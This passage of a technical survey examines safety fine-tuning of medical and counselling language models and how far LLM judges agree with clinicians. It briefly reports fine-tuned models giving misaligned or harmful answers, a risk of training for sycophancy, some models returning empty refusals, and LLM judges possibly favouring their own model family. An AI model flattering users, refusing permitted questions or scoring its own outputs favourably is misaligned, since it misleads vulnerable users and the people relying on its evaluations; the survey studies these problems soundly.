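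Real medical data can also be less safe than they look. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to score 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. The model rated only 27.7% of the doctors' answers relatively safe. The criteria include overconfident diagnosis and unlicensed practice as well as harmful advice, so the other answers were not necessarily malicious or wrong. A doctor who knows the patient's history may reasonably say things that a chatbot should not copy.

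### Mixing in safe examples

The simplest remedy is to add examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate of the most harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. When they mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, the rate was 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. Even the best result reversed less than half of the increase.

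Han, Kumar and colleagues trained three medical models on 900 examples of refusing harmful medical requests, 900 of refusing harmful general requests, or both. Either set made the models less likely to comply with both kinds of request, and combining the sets reduced compliance most. The models did about as well on exams as before. However, these examples taught the models to refuse, and a counselling model also needs examples of what to say to someone in danger.

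Shi and colleagues tested a mixture much closer to counselling, because their data contain real people's questions and single replies. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 of the doctors' answers to make them safer without making them useless, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites. The researchers then trained two small general-purpose models to minimise

$$L = \rho\, L_{\text{safety}} + (1-\rho)\, L_{\text{task}},$$

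where $L_{\text{safety}}$ is the average loss on a mostly rewritten set and $L_{\text{task}}$ the average loss on 50,000 unscreened exchanges. The weight $\rho$ sets how much the safety data count. An LLM judge decided which answers to a patient-safety test were safe, and GPT-4 scored medical quality on a separate test.

| Weight on safety data | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answers | Llama 3.1 8B: quality | Qwen3 8B: safe answers | Qwen3 8B: quality |
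|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0% | 19.9 | 69.7% | 33.5 |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 21.3 | 78.5% | 34.2 |
| 1 | 74.7% | 19.8 | 86.3% | 33.0 |

Shi and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and capability when the weight on safety data exceeds 0.5. The loss of capability looks small to me. Training Llama on only safety data, rather than none, nearly doubled its share of safe answers and lowered its quality score by 0.1 points. However, the rewrites followed the same five risk categories as the safety test, so the gains may be smaller for other dangers. The table also includes only fine-tuned models, so it compares training mixtures and doesn't show how much safety the fine-tuning itself removed.

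### Filtering, preferences and re-testing

Developers can also remove unsafe examples. Shi and colleagues built a selector that weights each candidate example while the model trains on both the candidates and the clinician-reviewed answers. In effect, an example loses weight if the model still predicts its answer poorly. A penalty stops the selector from putting nearly all the weight on a few examples.

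Llama gave safe answers 57.3% of the time after training on all 25,000 candidate examples, and 69.3% after training on the 20,000 that the selector ranked highest. But dropping 5,000 examples at random also raised the rate, to 62.9%. Random removal shouldn't make the data safer, so part of the selector's improvement may be due to chance or to less training. The selector beat the next-best method by 4.6 points, less than the 5.6-point gain from random removal. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether its lead is real.

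Filtering works less well if most of the data are bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on harmful career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to broader questions were misaligned. They used gradients to estimate each example's influence, but removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate only to about 40%. Training on a random 5% of the data produced roughly the full effect. A developer who finds deliberately harmful advice in a dataset should therefore try to remove all of it, not just the most influential examples.

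Training on good data can also repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice for 35 steps. Only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned afterwards. This is encouraging, but the test measured malicious answers, and a model can pass it and still be too agreeable or miss a crisis.

Preference training might address those subtler faults. Clinicians could choose between two warm replies to the man who has stopped taking lithium, one that praises his decision and one that gently questions it. With DPO, the model would learn from the pair by minimising

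$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $x$ is his message, $y^+$ the reply that clinicians preferred, $y^-$ the other reply and $p_0$ the model before this training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the model to its earlier behaviour. Because both replies are warm, the pair teaches the model to disagree when it should, without teaching it to be cold. The method depends on the clinicians' choices, and if they tend to prefer the more soothing reply, it could make sycophancy worse.

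Whatever the training method, developers need to test the model again afterwards. Qi and colleagues recommend testing with a broad set of harmful requests and not using a model that fails. Those requests would not have revealed the warm models' errors, so tests of a counselling model should also include false beliefs expressed by sad people, indirect signs of a crisis and requests for a diagnosis, along with harmless versions to detect needless refusals. Developers should give the starting model the same messages to see what the training changed.

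Detecting rare failures requires a large test. If a model mishandles a share $f$ of crisis messages, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent messages is $1-(1-f)^n$. At a failure rate of 1%, a developer needs to test about 300 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

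## How LLM judges score answers and how far clinicians agree

Three hundred crisis messages are a lot for clinicians to read, and developers have to repeat the review each time they retrain the model. Most therefore use an LLM judge, whose errors depend a good deal on how the question is worded in the grading prompt.

### From an answer to a score

To grade a model's answer to the woman whose brother wants their late mother's house cleared, a program copies her message, the answer and a criterion into the grading prompt and sends it to the judge. The judge returns something like "Empathy: 4". The program stores the number, repeats the process for the other answers, and averages the scores for each model. It also needs a rule for output in the wrong format. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers and colleagues recovered the verdict from damaged output where they could, retried where they couldn't,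 and excluded the rest.

In the main *CounselBench* experiment, Li and colleagues had each judge give all six ratings at once, "without any explanation". Most of the ratings used numerical scales, which only work if the judge and the clinicians mean the same thing by a score of 4. Yes/no questions avoid that problem but don't record degrees of quality.

Li and colleagues also had the judges copy out any sentence that was toxic, incorrect or medical advice, or write "N/A" if there were none. Quotes take longer to process because a program has to match them to sentences in the answer, but they show where the supposed fault is, so a person can check it quickly.

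Flathers and colleagues used checklists. Their conversations come from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, for which physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Each criterion has points, which are negative if it describes a fault. The judge receives one criterion at a time and returns true or false. The score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i},$$

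where $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. An invented checklist for the grieving woman might give 5 points for dealing with the deadline, 3 for acknowledging her loss and 2 for suggesting someone who could help, and take away 4 for a diagnosis. An answer that deals with the deadline and acknowledges her loss, but also diagnoses her, would score $(5+3-4)/10 = 0.4$.

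With a checklist, physicians have already decided what matters, so the judge only has to answer small questions. But someone has to write a list for every conversation, and an answer gets no credit for a good idea that no physician foresaw. Empty answers can also earn points. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 together returned empty refusals to 13 of the conversations. Most of these scored zero or less, but a few scored slightly above zero, presumably because a criterion rewarded leaving something out or a judge made a mistake.

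Any of these formats can also go to a jury, meaning several judges whose votes or scores a program combines.

### What the agreement figures mean

Suppose clinicians and a judge each check 100 answers for one fault, with these results:

| | Clinicians: fault | Clinicians: no fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: fault** | 12 | 13 |
| **Judge: no fault** | 8 | 67 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which they agree, here $(12+67)/100 = 0.79$. A judge that never found a fault would score slightly higher, at 0.80.

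The F1 score ignores the 67 answers that both sides passed. It combines the judge's precision (12 of its 25 flags are right) with its recall (it finds 12 of the 20 real faults):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 12}{2 \times 12 + 13 + 8} = 0.53.$$

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for agreement by luck. The clinicians find a fault in 20% of answers and the judge in 25%, so if their verdicts were unrelated they would still agree $0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.75 = 65\%$ of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers:

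$$\kappa = \frac{0.79 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.40.$$

A judge that always answered "no" would have a kappa of 0, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and works with more than two raters.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). Suppose the clinicians give three models average scores of 2, 3 and 4 for empathy, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The judge is always one point too generous but separates the models perfectly. Badawi and colleagues report two versions of the ICC, which for one judge and one set of human scores are

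$$\text{ICC}_C = \frac{M_R - M_E}{M_R + M_E}, \qquad \text{ICC}_A = \frac{M_R - M_E}{M_R + M_E + \frac{2}{n}(M_C - M_E)}.$$

$M_R$ measures how much the $n$ models differ, $M_C$ how much the two raters' averages differ, and $M_E$ the variation that neither explains. In the example they are 2, 1.5 and 0. The consistency version, $\text{ICC}_C$, is a perfect 1, while the absolute version, $\text{ICC}_A$, is 0.67 because it counts the extra point as disagreement. A consistently generous judge can still be used to choose between models, but not to decide whether a model meets a minimum score for release.

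### Nine judges and 100 professionals

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had experts and LLM judges choose the better of two answers. The LLM judges agreed with clinical psychologists on 64% of overall preferences about mental-health answers, and with dietitians on 68% about diet. Random choices would agree about half the time, so the researchers advised keeping experts in the evaluation process.

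Li and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison, in which nine LLM judges, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, rated the same 400 answers as the 100 professionals. The table shows the overall quality ratings out of 5.

| Who wrote the answers | Professionals | Nine judges: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.73 (3.92–5.00) |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 4.08 (3.10–4.58) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 4.37 (3.43–4.91) |
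| Therapists on CounselChat | 2.60 | 4.01 (3.17–4.60) |

Most LLM judges were too generous. Three of them gave Llama 3.3's 100 answers an average score that rounds to 5, the maximum. GPT-5 was the exception, scoring GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 a little lower than the professionals did.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the judges' rankings "diverged sharply" from the professionals', except for GPT-5's. Their main evidence is that the professionals rated Gemini lowest of the three models, while every judge rated it above GPT-4. But the professionals' average ratings for Gemini and GPT-4 differ by only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.72$). GPT-5 also rated Gemini above GPT-4, so it isn't an exception here. All nine judges ranked Llama 3.3 best, as the professionals did, and its lead was by far the clearest difference between the models.

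The therapists' answers are better evidence that the judges and professionals disagree. The professionals rated them 0.68 points below GPT-4's, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance. Four judges, including GPT-5, rated the therapists slightly above GPT-4, and one rated them equal. On average, the judges overrated the therapists by 1.41 points and Llama 3.3 by 0.44. Part of that difference is unavoidable because the professionals' score for Llama was only 0.71 points below the maximum. Still, the judges' main fault here was failing to mark down poor answers, whoever wrote them, rather than favouring text written by language models.

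The LLM judges and the professionals agreed less on safety. The professionals gave the therapists' answers an average of 2.56 for toxicity, where 1 is "not toxic at all", and no judge gave them an average above 1.05. The professionals found medical advice in 7% to 17% of answers, depending on who wrote them, and the judges found it in 0% to 7%.

The judges had to quote faulty sentences, which Li and colleagues compared with the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. Of the 111 sentences flagged as toxic, seven judges found none, GPT-5 found one and GPT-3.5 Turbo found three. Of the 61 flagged for medical advice, the best judge, Llama 3.3, found 17.

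The wording of the judges' prompt may explain much of their failure on toxicity. In AI research, "toxic" usually refers to insults, threats and slurs, which counselling answers rarely contain. The *CounselBench* rubric also covers dismissive and stigmatising language, but the judges were asked only whether the answer was toxic. An easy way to test this explanation would be to ask them instead for any sentence that could make the person seeking help feel dismissed.

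Of the 102 sentences that at least two professionals had flagged for factual errors, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 46 and GPT-5 found 37. No other judge found more than nine. All 46 that Gemini found were in the therapists' answers. It found none of the 27 in the models' answers, some of which it had written. Li and colleagues don't report how many sentences the judges quoted that no professional had flagged, so a judge could have found more of the flagged sentences just by quoting more text.

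### When the prompt names the fault

Li and colleagues used a different prompt for the adversarial questions. It named one fault, such as "The response is apathetic", and included an example of an answer with that fault and two clinicians' comments on it. The judge then decided whether a new answer had the same fault. Eight judges classified answers from nine general-purpose models. A mental-health professional labelled each of the 1,080 answers using the same definitions and examples.

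Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.50, with an accuracy of 0.70. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest accuracy, at 0.74, with an F1 of 0.41. The professionals found the fault in about 26% of answers, so always answering "no" would also give an accuracy of 0.74, and always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.42. The best judges therefore did little or no better than a fixed answer on these measures.

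Kappa gives a slightly fairer picture, because neither fixed answer can score above 0 on it. Li and colleagues don't report it, but it follows from their figures if they calculated F1 over all the answers together. With accuracy $A$ and a true fault rate $p$, the share of answers that the judge flags is

$$\frac{F_1(1-A)}{1-F_1} + (1-A) - p.$$

For Claude, this gives 34% and a kappa of about 0.29. The other judges' kappas range from about 0.15 to 0.26. Agreement was better than chance, but too weak for anyone to rely on a single verdict.

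The formula also shows that six of the eight judges flagged more answers than the professionals did. In the first experiment, by contrast, judges overlooked medical advice. Llama 3.3, for instance, flagged medical advice in 1% of its own answers to the ordinary questions, while the professionals flagged it in 14%. It flagged about 43% of all the answers to the adversarial questions when given the prompt that named a fault.

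GPT-4.1, the judge from the validity check on Meditron and MentaLLaMA, shows which faults were responsible. These are the average rates across the nine models:

| Fault | Professionals | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Names a specific medication | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Suggests a therapy technique | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Speculates about symptoms | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Judgmental | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Apathetic | 0.26 | 0.28 |
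| Unsupported assumptions | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The gap is largest for medication, where GPT-4.1 found the fault in 55% of Llama 3.3's answers and the professionals found it in 10%. The example in the prompt may have contributed. In it, GPT-4 mentions that a class of antidepressants is often the first treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder and advises the person to consult a professional. A judge that followed this example closely would flag any answer that mentioned a type of drug. The professionals saw the same example but evidently used a different threshold.

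The prompt was also leading, because its only example was a "Yes" and, as in the validity check, the judge had to explain why the issue was present even when its verdict was "No". However, the answers also differed from those in the first experiment, because clinicians had written the adversarial questions to provoke these faults. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would need to give the same judge both prompts for the same answers.

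A judge can match the professionals' average ratings and still compare models incorrectly. GPT-4.1 did fairly well on apathy, where both it and the professionals rated GPT-3.5 Turbo the most apathetic and Gemini 1.5 Pro the next. They also agreed closely about which models suggested techniques. But the professionals rated 25% of GPT-4's answers and about 10% of Llama 3.3's as judgmental, while GPT-4.1 rated 2% of GPT-4's and 22% of Llama 3.3's that way. Each of the professionals' rates comes from about 20 answers, so some of this difference is noise. Even so, the disagreement weakens the earlier evidence that MentaLLaMA was unusually judgmental, which also depends on GPT-4.1's ratings.

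### Seven qualities, scored by four judges

*MentalAlign-70k*, the part of MentalBench that tests judges, lets us compare criteria. Badawi and colleagues took 1,000 conversations with ten replies each, one from the original dataset and nine from models. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies on seven attributes, and so did GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge gave 70,000 ratings. The ranges below cover the four model judges.

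| Attribute | Consistency ICC | Absolute ICC | Judge's average minus experts' | Experts' lowest and highest model averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 3.07, 4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 3.32, 4.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 3.62, 4.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73–0.90 | 0.39–0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 3.20, 4.72 |
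| Understanding | 0.36–0.87 | 0.18–0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 4.07, 4.89 |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 4.08, 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 4.46, 4.96 |

The LLM judges distinguished well between the models on guidance, informativeness and empathy, though their empathy scores were much too high. Badawi and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can't yet assess safety reliably, and suggest that judging safety and relevance may need expertise that language models lack.

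The last column suggests another reason. The experts gave every model between 4.46 and 4.96 for safety, and when the things being compared differ so little, even small errors make an ICC low. The judges' errors on individual safety ratings were smaller than on any other attribute. The data contain too few unsafe answers to show how well the judges recognise them. The narrow range can't explain everything, though, because two of the four judges, GPT-4o and o4-mini, did considerably better on understanding than on relevance, even though the two attributes had almost the same range.

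These ICCs also describe averages over 1,000 replies, and say little about single ones. For informativeness, Claude's consistency ICC was 0.92 and its average was only 0.10 points below the experts'. But its mean squared error was 0.83, and removing the effect of the average difference leaves

$$\sqrt{0.83 - 0.10^2} \approx 0.9,$$

or nearly a full point on a five-point scale. A developer could use this judge to compare two models on a thousand questions, but not to decide whether one particular reply was informative.

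### Whole conversations

Judging a whole conversation is harder, because a judge has to weigh good moments against bad ones. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) tested such judging in *MindEval*, a benchmark from the digital health company Sword Health. One language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, another acts as the clinician, and a judge rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five aspects of clinical skill. The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings with those of four psychologists on 60 of these conversations.

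They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of conversation pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that two raters order 70% of pairs the same way. Claude's tau with individual psychologists ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, and the tau between pairs of psychologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.39.

Pombal and colleagues' judge agreed with the psychologists about as well as the psychologists agreed with one another, which was not very well, so the paper's phrase "correlates strongly" overstates the agreement. When two clinician models had talked to the same patient, Claude's scores and the psychologists' average scores rated the same model higher 67% of the time. That is enough to rank models over many conversations if their quality differs clearly.

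Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a study of the VERA-MH safety test. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. The judge and the clinicians rated whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of an AI system. They could rate each point as "best practice", "high potential for harm" or a middle level for flawed but fairly safe behaviour, or mark it as not relevant if the user showed no sign of risk.

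Three of six licensed clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77. The researchers then compared the ratings of four LLM judges with the clinicians' majority rating. Agreement was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A majority rating contains fewer individual mistakes than a single clinician's rating, so it is easier to agree with. The best judges' agreement with the majority therefore doesn't show that they were more reliable than a clinician. Still, adding GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater left alpha almost unchanged at 0.76, which is a good result. The judges were also very stable, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98 between repeated runs of the same judge.

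The agreement is less reassuring for the most serious failures. The clinicians' consensus rated 106 cases as having "high potential for harm". GPT-5.2 identified 90 of them and Sonnet 4.5 identified 82, so a developer who relied on either judge alone would have missed 15% or 23% respectively.

Bentley and colleagues work for Spring Health, the mental-health company where the clinicians also worked. The clinicians trained on the rubric and received feedback between batches, which probably helped them apply it the same way. Clinicians elsewhere might therefore agree less with each other and with the judges.

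### What judges can see

Much of the gap between *CounselBench* and VERA-MH comes from their instructions. The VERA-MH rating form breaks the five dimensions into 30 specific items. For example, a judge checks whether the chatbot asked at least one clear question about safety or suicidal thoughts, rather than deciding in general whether it handled suicide risk well. GPT-4o found a serious failure to ask in 50% of conversations, compared with 53% in the clinicians' ratings.

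GPT-4o did worse at judging whether a chatbot kept to the limits of an AI system. It found high potential for harm in 3 of 90 conversations (3%), compared with 14% of the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians' most common reason was that the chatbot had diagnosed the user. A chatbot can do that without using the word "diagnosis", for instance by saying that someone's experiences "sound like" a particular disorder. Whether such a phrase exceeds an AI system's limits depends partly on professional custom.

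Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, a study of how chatbots answer people with psychosis. They turned 16 published case descriptions into first-person messages and collected answers from four chatbots. With help from clinicians, they wrote seven yes/no criteria, such as whether an answer validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people rated all 64 answers on each criterion and settled their disagreements, which gave 448 verdicts to compare with the judges'.

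The kappas were 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. Gemini agreed perfectly with the human verdicts on whether an answer failed to suggest professional help. Agreement was lowest on whether an answer encouraged or embellished the delusion, where a jury of all three judges had a kappa of only 0.34.

Some answers obviously embellish a delusion. When one person wrote that they could grant wishes and that green shadows were trying to steal this power, Llama suggested building a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". But an answer can also accept a delusion just by asking what the shadows want, and a rater then has to decide whether it goes beyond sympathy and encourages the delusion.

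These kappas are far higher than those from the adversarial *CounselBench* questions, although both studies used yes/no questions. The psychosis study's detailed criteria, each with examples, probably helped, as did its settled verdicts, since a single professional's label, as in *CounselBench*, contains more individual error. However, the two raters in the psychosis study had no clinical training, so agreement with them shows that a judge can apply the written criteria as another careful reader would, but is weaker evidence that it would agree with a psychiatrist.

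The studies suggest that LLM judges do best when the criterion refers to something a reader can point to in the text, such as a referral, a direct question or a named technique. They do worse when the verdict depends on how a vulnerable person would take a sentence, or on what a profession allows. Criteria about medication can be difficult even though a drug's name is easy to find, because the judge must decide whether the answer recommends the drug or only mentions it. A prompt would have to explain that distinction.

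### More than one judge

A jury is supposed to cancel out individual mistakes. If three judges are each right with probability $a$ and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right with probability

$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a).$$

For $a = 0.9$, this is 0.972. But in the psychosis study, the jury's kappa was 0.74, slightly lower than Gemini's alone. Two weaker judges can outvote a better one, and judges trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. On toxicity in *CounselBench*, a majority vote of all nine judges would have found none of the 111 sentences.

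For the same reason, agreement between LLM judges is poor evidence that they are right. In *HealthBench-Psych*, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 20 models almost identically (Kendall's tau 0.93 to 0.95). Flathers and colleagues had clinicians choose the conversations, but they did not compare the judges' verdicts with those of clinicians.

The judges differed in severity. Gemini's scores were 0.077 above the overall average, and Claude's were 0.045 below it. This 0.12 difference is larger than the gap between the models in first and fifteenth place, so scores from different judges can't be compared. Using the same jury for every model avoids this problem, though it doesn't necessarily make the scores more correct.

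### Length and family resemblance

Researchers in other fields have found that judges tend to favour long answers, and Liu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 did so when it compared ChatCounselor with ChatGPT. Pombal and colleagues tested for this bias by telling the clinician models, which normally wrote more than ten sentences per turn, to write fewer than four. The best models' scores fell, but the worst models' scores and the overall average rose, so Claude, the judge, did not simply reward length. The *CounselBench* judges don't seem to have done so either, since they all preferred Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-4, although the published examples of Gemini's answers are much shorter.

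Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as the judge in *MindEval*, GPT-5 rose by an average of 1.58 places in the ranking of 12 clinician models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, Gemini fell by 0.36 places. GPT-5's rise could be due to favouritism, or Claude could have scored it too low. Only psychologists' ratings of GPT-5 could show which explanation is right, and the psychologists in the study did not rate it.

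The evidence from *CounselBench* on whether LLM judges score their own answers too highly is just as mixed. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored its own answers 0.61 points higher than GPT-4's, a wider gap than any other judge gave, while the professionals scored the two almost the same. But GPT-4 also scored Gemini's answers higher than its own.

A lenient judge can seem to favour its own answers when it gives all answers high scores. Flathers and colleagues found that some judges seemed to strongly favour their own answers and others to mark them down heavily, but these differences almost disappeared after they corrected for each judge's severity. In *VERA-MH*, GPT-4o agreed most closely with the clinicians on conversations in which it was also the chatbot, but the other three judges did about as well on those conversations, which were probably easier to rate. Badawi and colleagues avoided this problem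 by excluding each judge's ratings of its own answers, and Reese and colleagues by choosing judges that had written none of the answers.

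## Measuring and correcting a judge's errors

GPT-4.1 accepted 81 of MentaLLaMA-chat-13B's 100 answers, but it may have accepted some that weren't replies and rejected some that were. Clinicians can estimate how often a judge makes each mistake by labelling a random sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of valid answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid answers that it rejects.

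Let $\theta$ be the true share of valid answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The share that the judge accepts, $p$, mixes valid answers it was right to accept with invalid ones it should have rejected:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978), who devised it for imperfect screening tests.

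Nobody has published GPT-4.1's error rates for the validity check, so this example assumes a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. MentaLLaMA's 81% then becomes $0.71/0.85 = 83.5\%$, and Meditron's 19% becomes $0.09/0.85 = 10.6\%$. MentaLLaMA's figure rises because most of its answers are valid, so the judge's mistakes are mostly wrong rejections. Most of Meditron's answers are invalid, and its figure falls because the judge would have accepted about nine of its 19 accepted answers by mistake.

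If the specificity were only 0.80, Meditron's figure would become $-0.01/0.75$, or about −1%, which is impossible. A judge with that specificity accepts a fifth of invalid answers, so it should accept about 20 out of 100 even if none is valid. Sampling error could easily produce 19 instead, so the count doesn't rule out a specificity of 0.80. At 0.70, however, a count of 19 or lower would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests.

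The same drop in specificity, from 0.90 to 0.80, lowers MentaLLaMA's corrected share of valid answers only from 83.5% to 81.3%. Its result depends much more on sensitivity. If GPT-4.1 accepted only 85% of valid answers and specificity stayed at 0.90, the corrected share would rise to 94.7%.

### The uncertainty of a corrected figure

A corrected figure is uncertain because both the test and the sample of human labels are limited. If the judge checks $n$ answers, and clinicians label $m_1$ valid and $m_0$ invalid ones, the variance is roughly

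$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right].$$

Collecting more verdicts from the judge shrinks only the first term in the brackets. The factor in front of the brackets grows as the judge gets closer to guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge accepts valid answers more often than invalid ones.

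Suppose clinicians had labelled 100 valid and 100 invalid answers and found the assumed error rates. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adjusts this formula slightly for small samples, would be 73–93% for MentaLLaMA and 0–22% for Meditron. Meditron would still be far behind, but we could not tell from the data whether it gives valid answers one time in five or never.

In a simulation with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues found that confidence intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true share, except at a few values where the two kinds of error happened to cancel. Intervals corrected for those errors contained it about 95% of the time.

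### When to skip the judge

Clinicians could also use their time to label a random sample of answers and report the share that are valid, with no judge involved. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare the number of labels that the two methods need for the same precision. The ratio of labels needed without a judge to labels needed with one is

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_0+q_1-1)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}\right]^2}.$$

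With the first set of assumed error rates, $\eta$ is about 1.9 for MentaLLaMA and 0.8 for Meditron. Using the judge would therefore cut the number of labels needed by nearly half for MentaLLaMA but increase it for Meditron. These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes unlimited verdicts from the judge and an ideal mix of valid and invalid answers to label.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and only 6 of the 56 pairings reduced the number of human labels needed. None did on a second test with images in its questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but $\eta$ was 0.25, so using this judge would have required four times as many human labels. GPT-5.5 was usually right, so a judge could be accurate without being good at spotting mistakes.

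Recognising a non-reply is probably easier than marking an exam question, so a judge may be worth using to measure validity. It is much less promising for detecting faults in answers to the adversarial *CounselBench* questions. The accuracy and F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best judges there, imply that it caught about 58% of faults and correctly passed about 74% of the other answers. Those rates give an $\eta$ of about 0.1, so estimating how common the faults are would take roughly ten times as many labels with the judge as without it.

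A simpler correction often works better than the Rogan–Gladen formula. The researcher takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the clinicians' average minus the judge's average on the labelled sample. If a judge accepts 81% of 2,000 answers, and on a random 200 of them the clinicians accept 168 and the judge 162, the estimate is $81\% + 3\% = 84\%$. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, and it also works for ratings from 1 to 5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that it gave less biased estimates and more efficient confidence intervals than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

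Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it still works when the share of valid answers differs between the labelled sample and the test answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. That matters if the labels come from an earlier project. If clinicians label a random sample of the answers being tested, the simpler method is better.

### Why each model needs its own sample

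Error rates can change from model to model because some failures are easier to see than others. A judge's specificity is an average over the kinds of invalid answer that a model gives:

$$q_0 = \sum_k w_k\, q_{0,k},$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the model's invalid answers that are of kind $k$, and $q_{0,k}$ is the share of that kind that the judge rejects. Suppose a judge rejects 99% of research abstracts but only 70% of comments on the person's post. If nine in ten of Meditron's failures were abstracts and the rest comments, the judge's specificity on Meditron would be 0.96. If all of MentaLLaMA's failures were comments, it would be 0.70. With a sensitivity of 0.95, MentaLLaMA's corrected share is 78.5% with its own specificity and 84.6% with the one borrowed from Meditron.

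Real judges do vary in this way. In Bentley and colleagues' VERA-MH study of suicide risk, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 for conversations with one chatbot and 0.71 for another. The clinicians' agreement with each other also varied, and practice ratings had suggested that chatbots with longer, more complicated replies were harder to rate consistently.

If the model usually replies, a random sample of 100 answers may contain very few invalid ones. Researchers can instead sample the answers the judge accepted and those it rejected separately, then weight each group by its real size. The judge accepted 81% of MentaLLaMA's answers, so if 96% of those and 20% of the rejected ones turn out to be valid, the overall valid share is $0.81 \times 0.96 + 0.19 \times 0.20 = 81.6\%$. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's stated confidence instead. With 200 labels,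 their typical error was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 when they sampled equal numbers from every group.

### When the clinicians disagree

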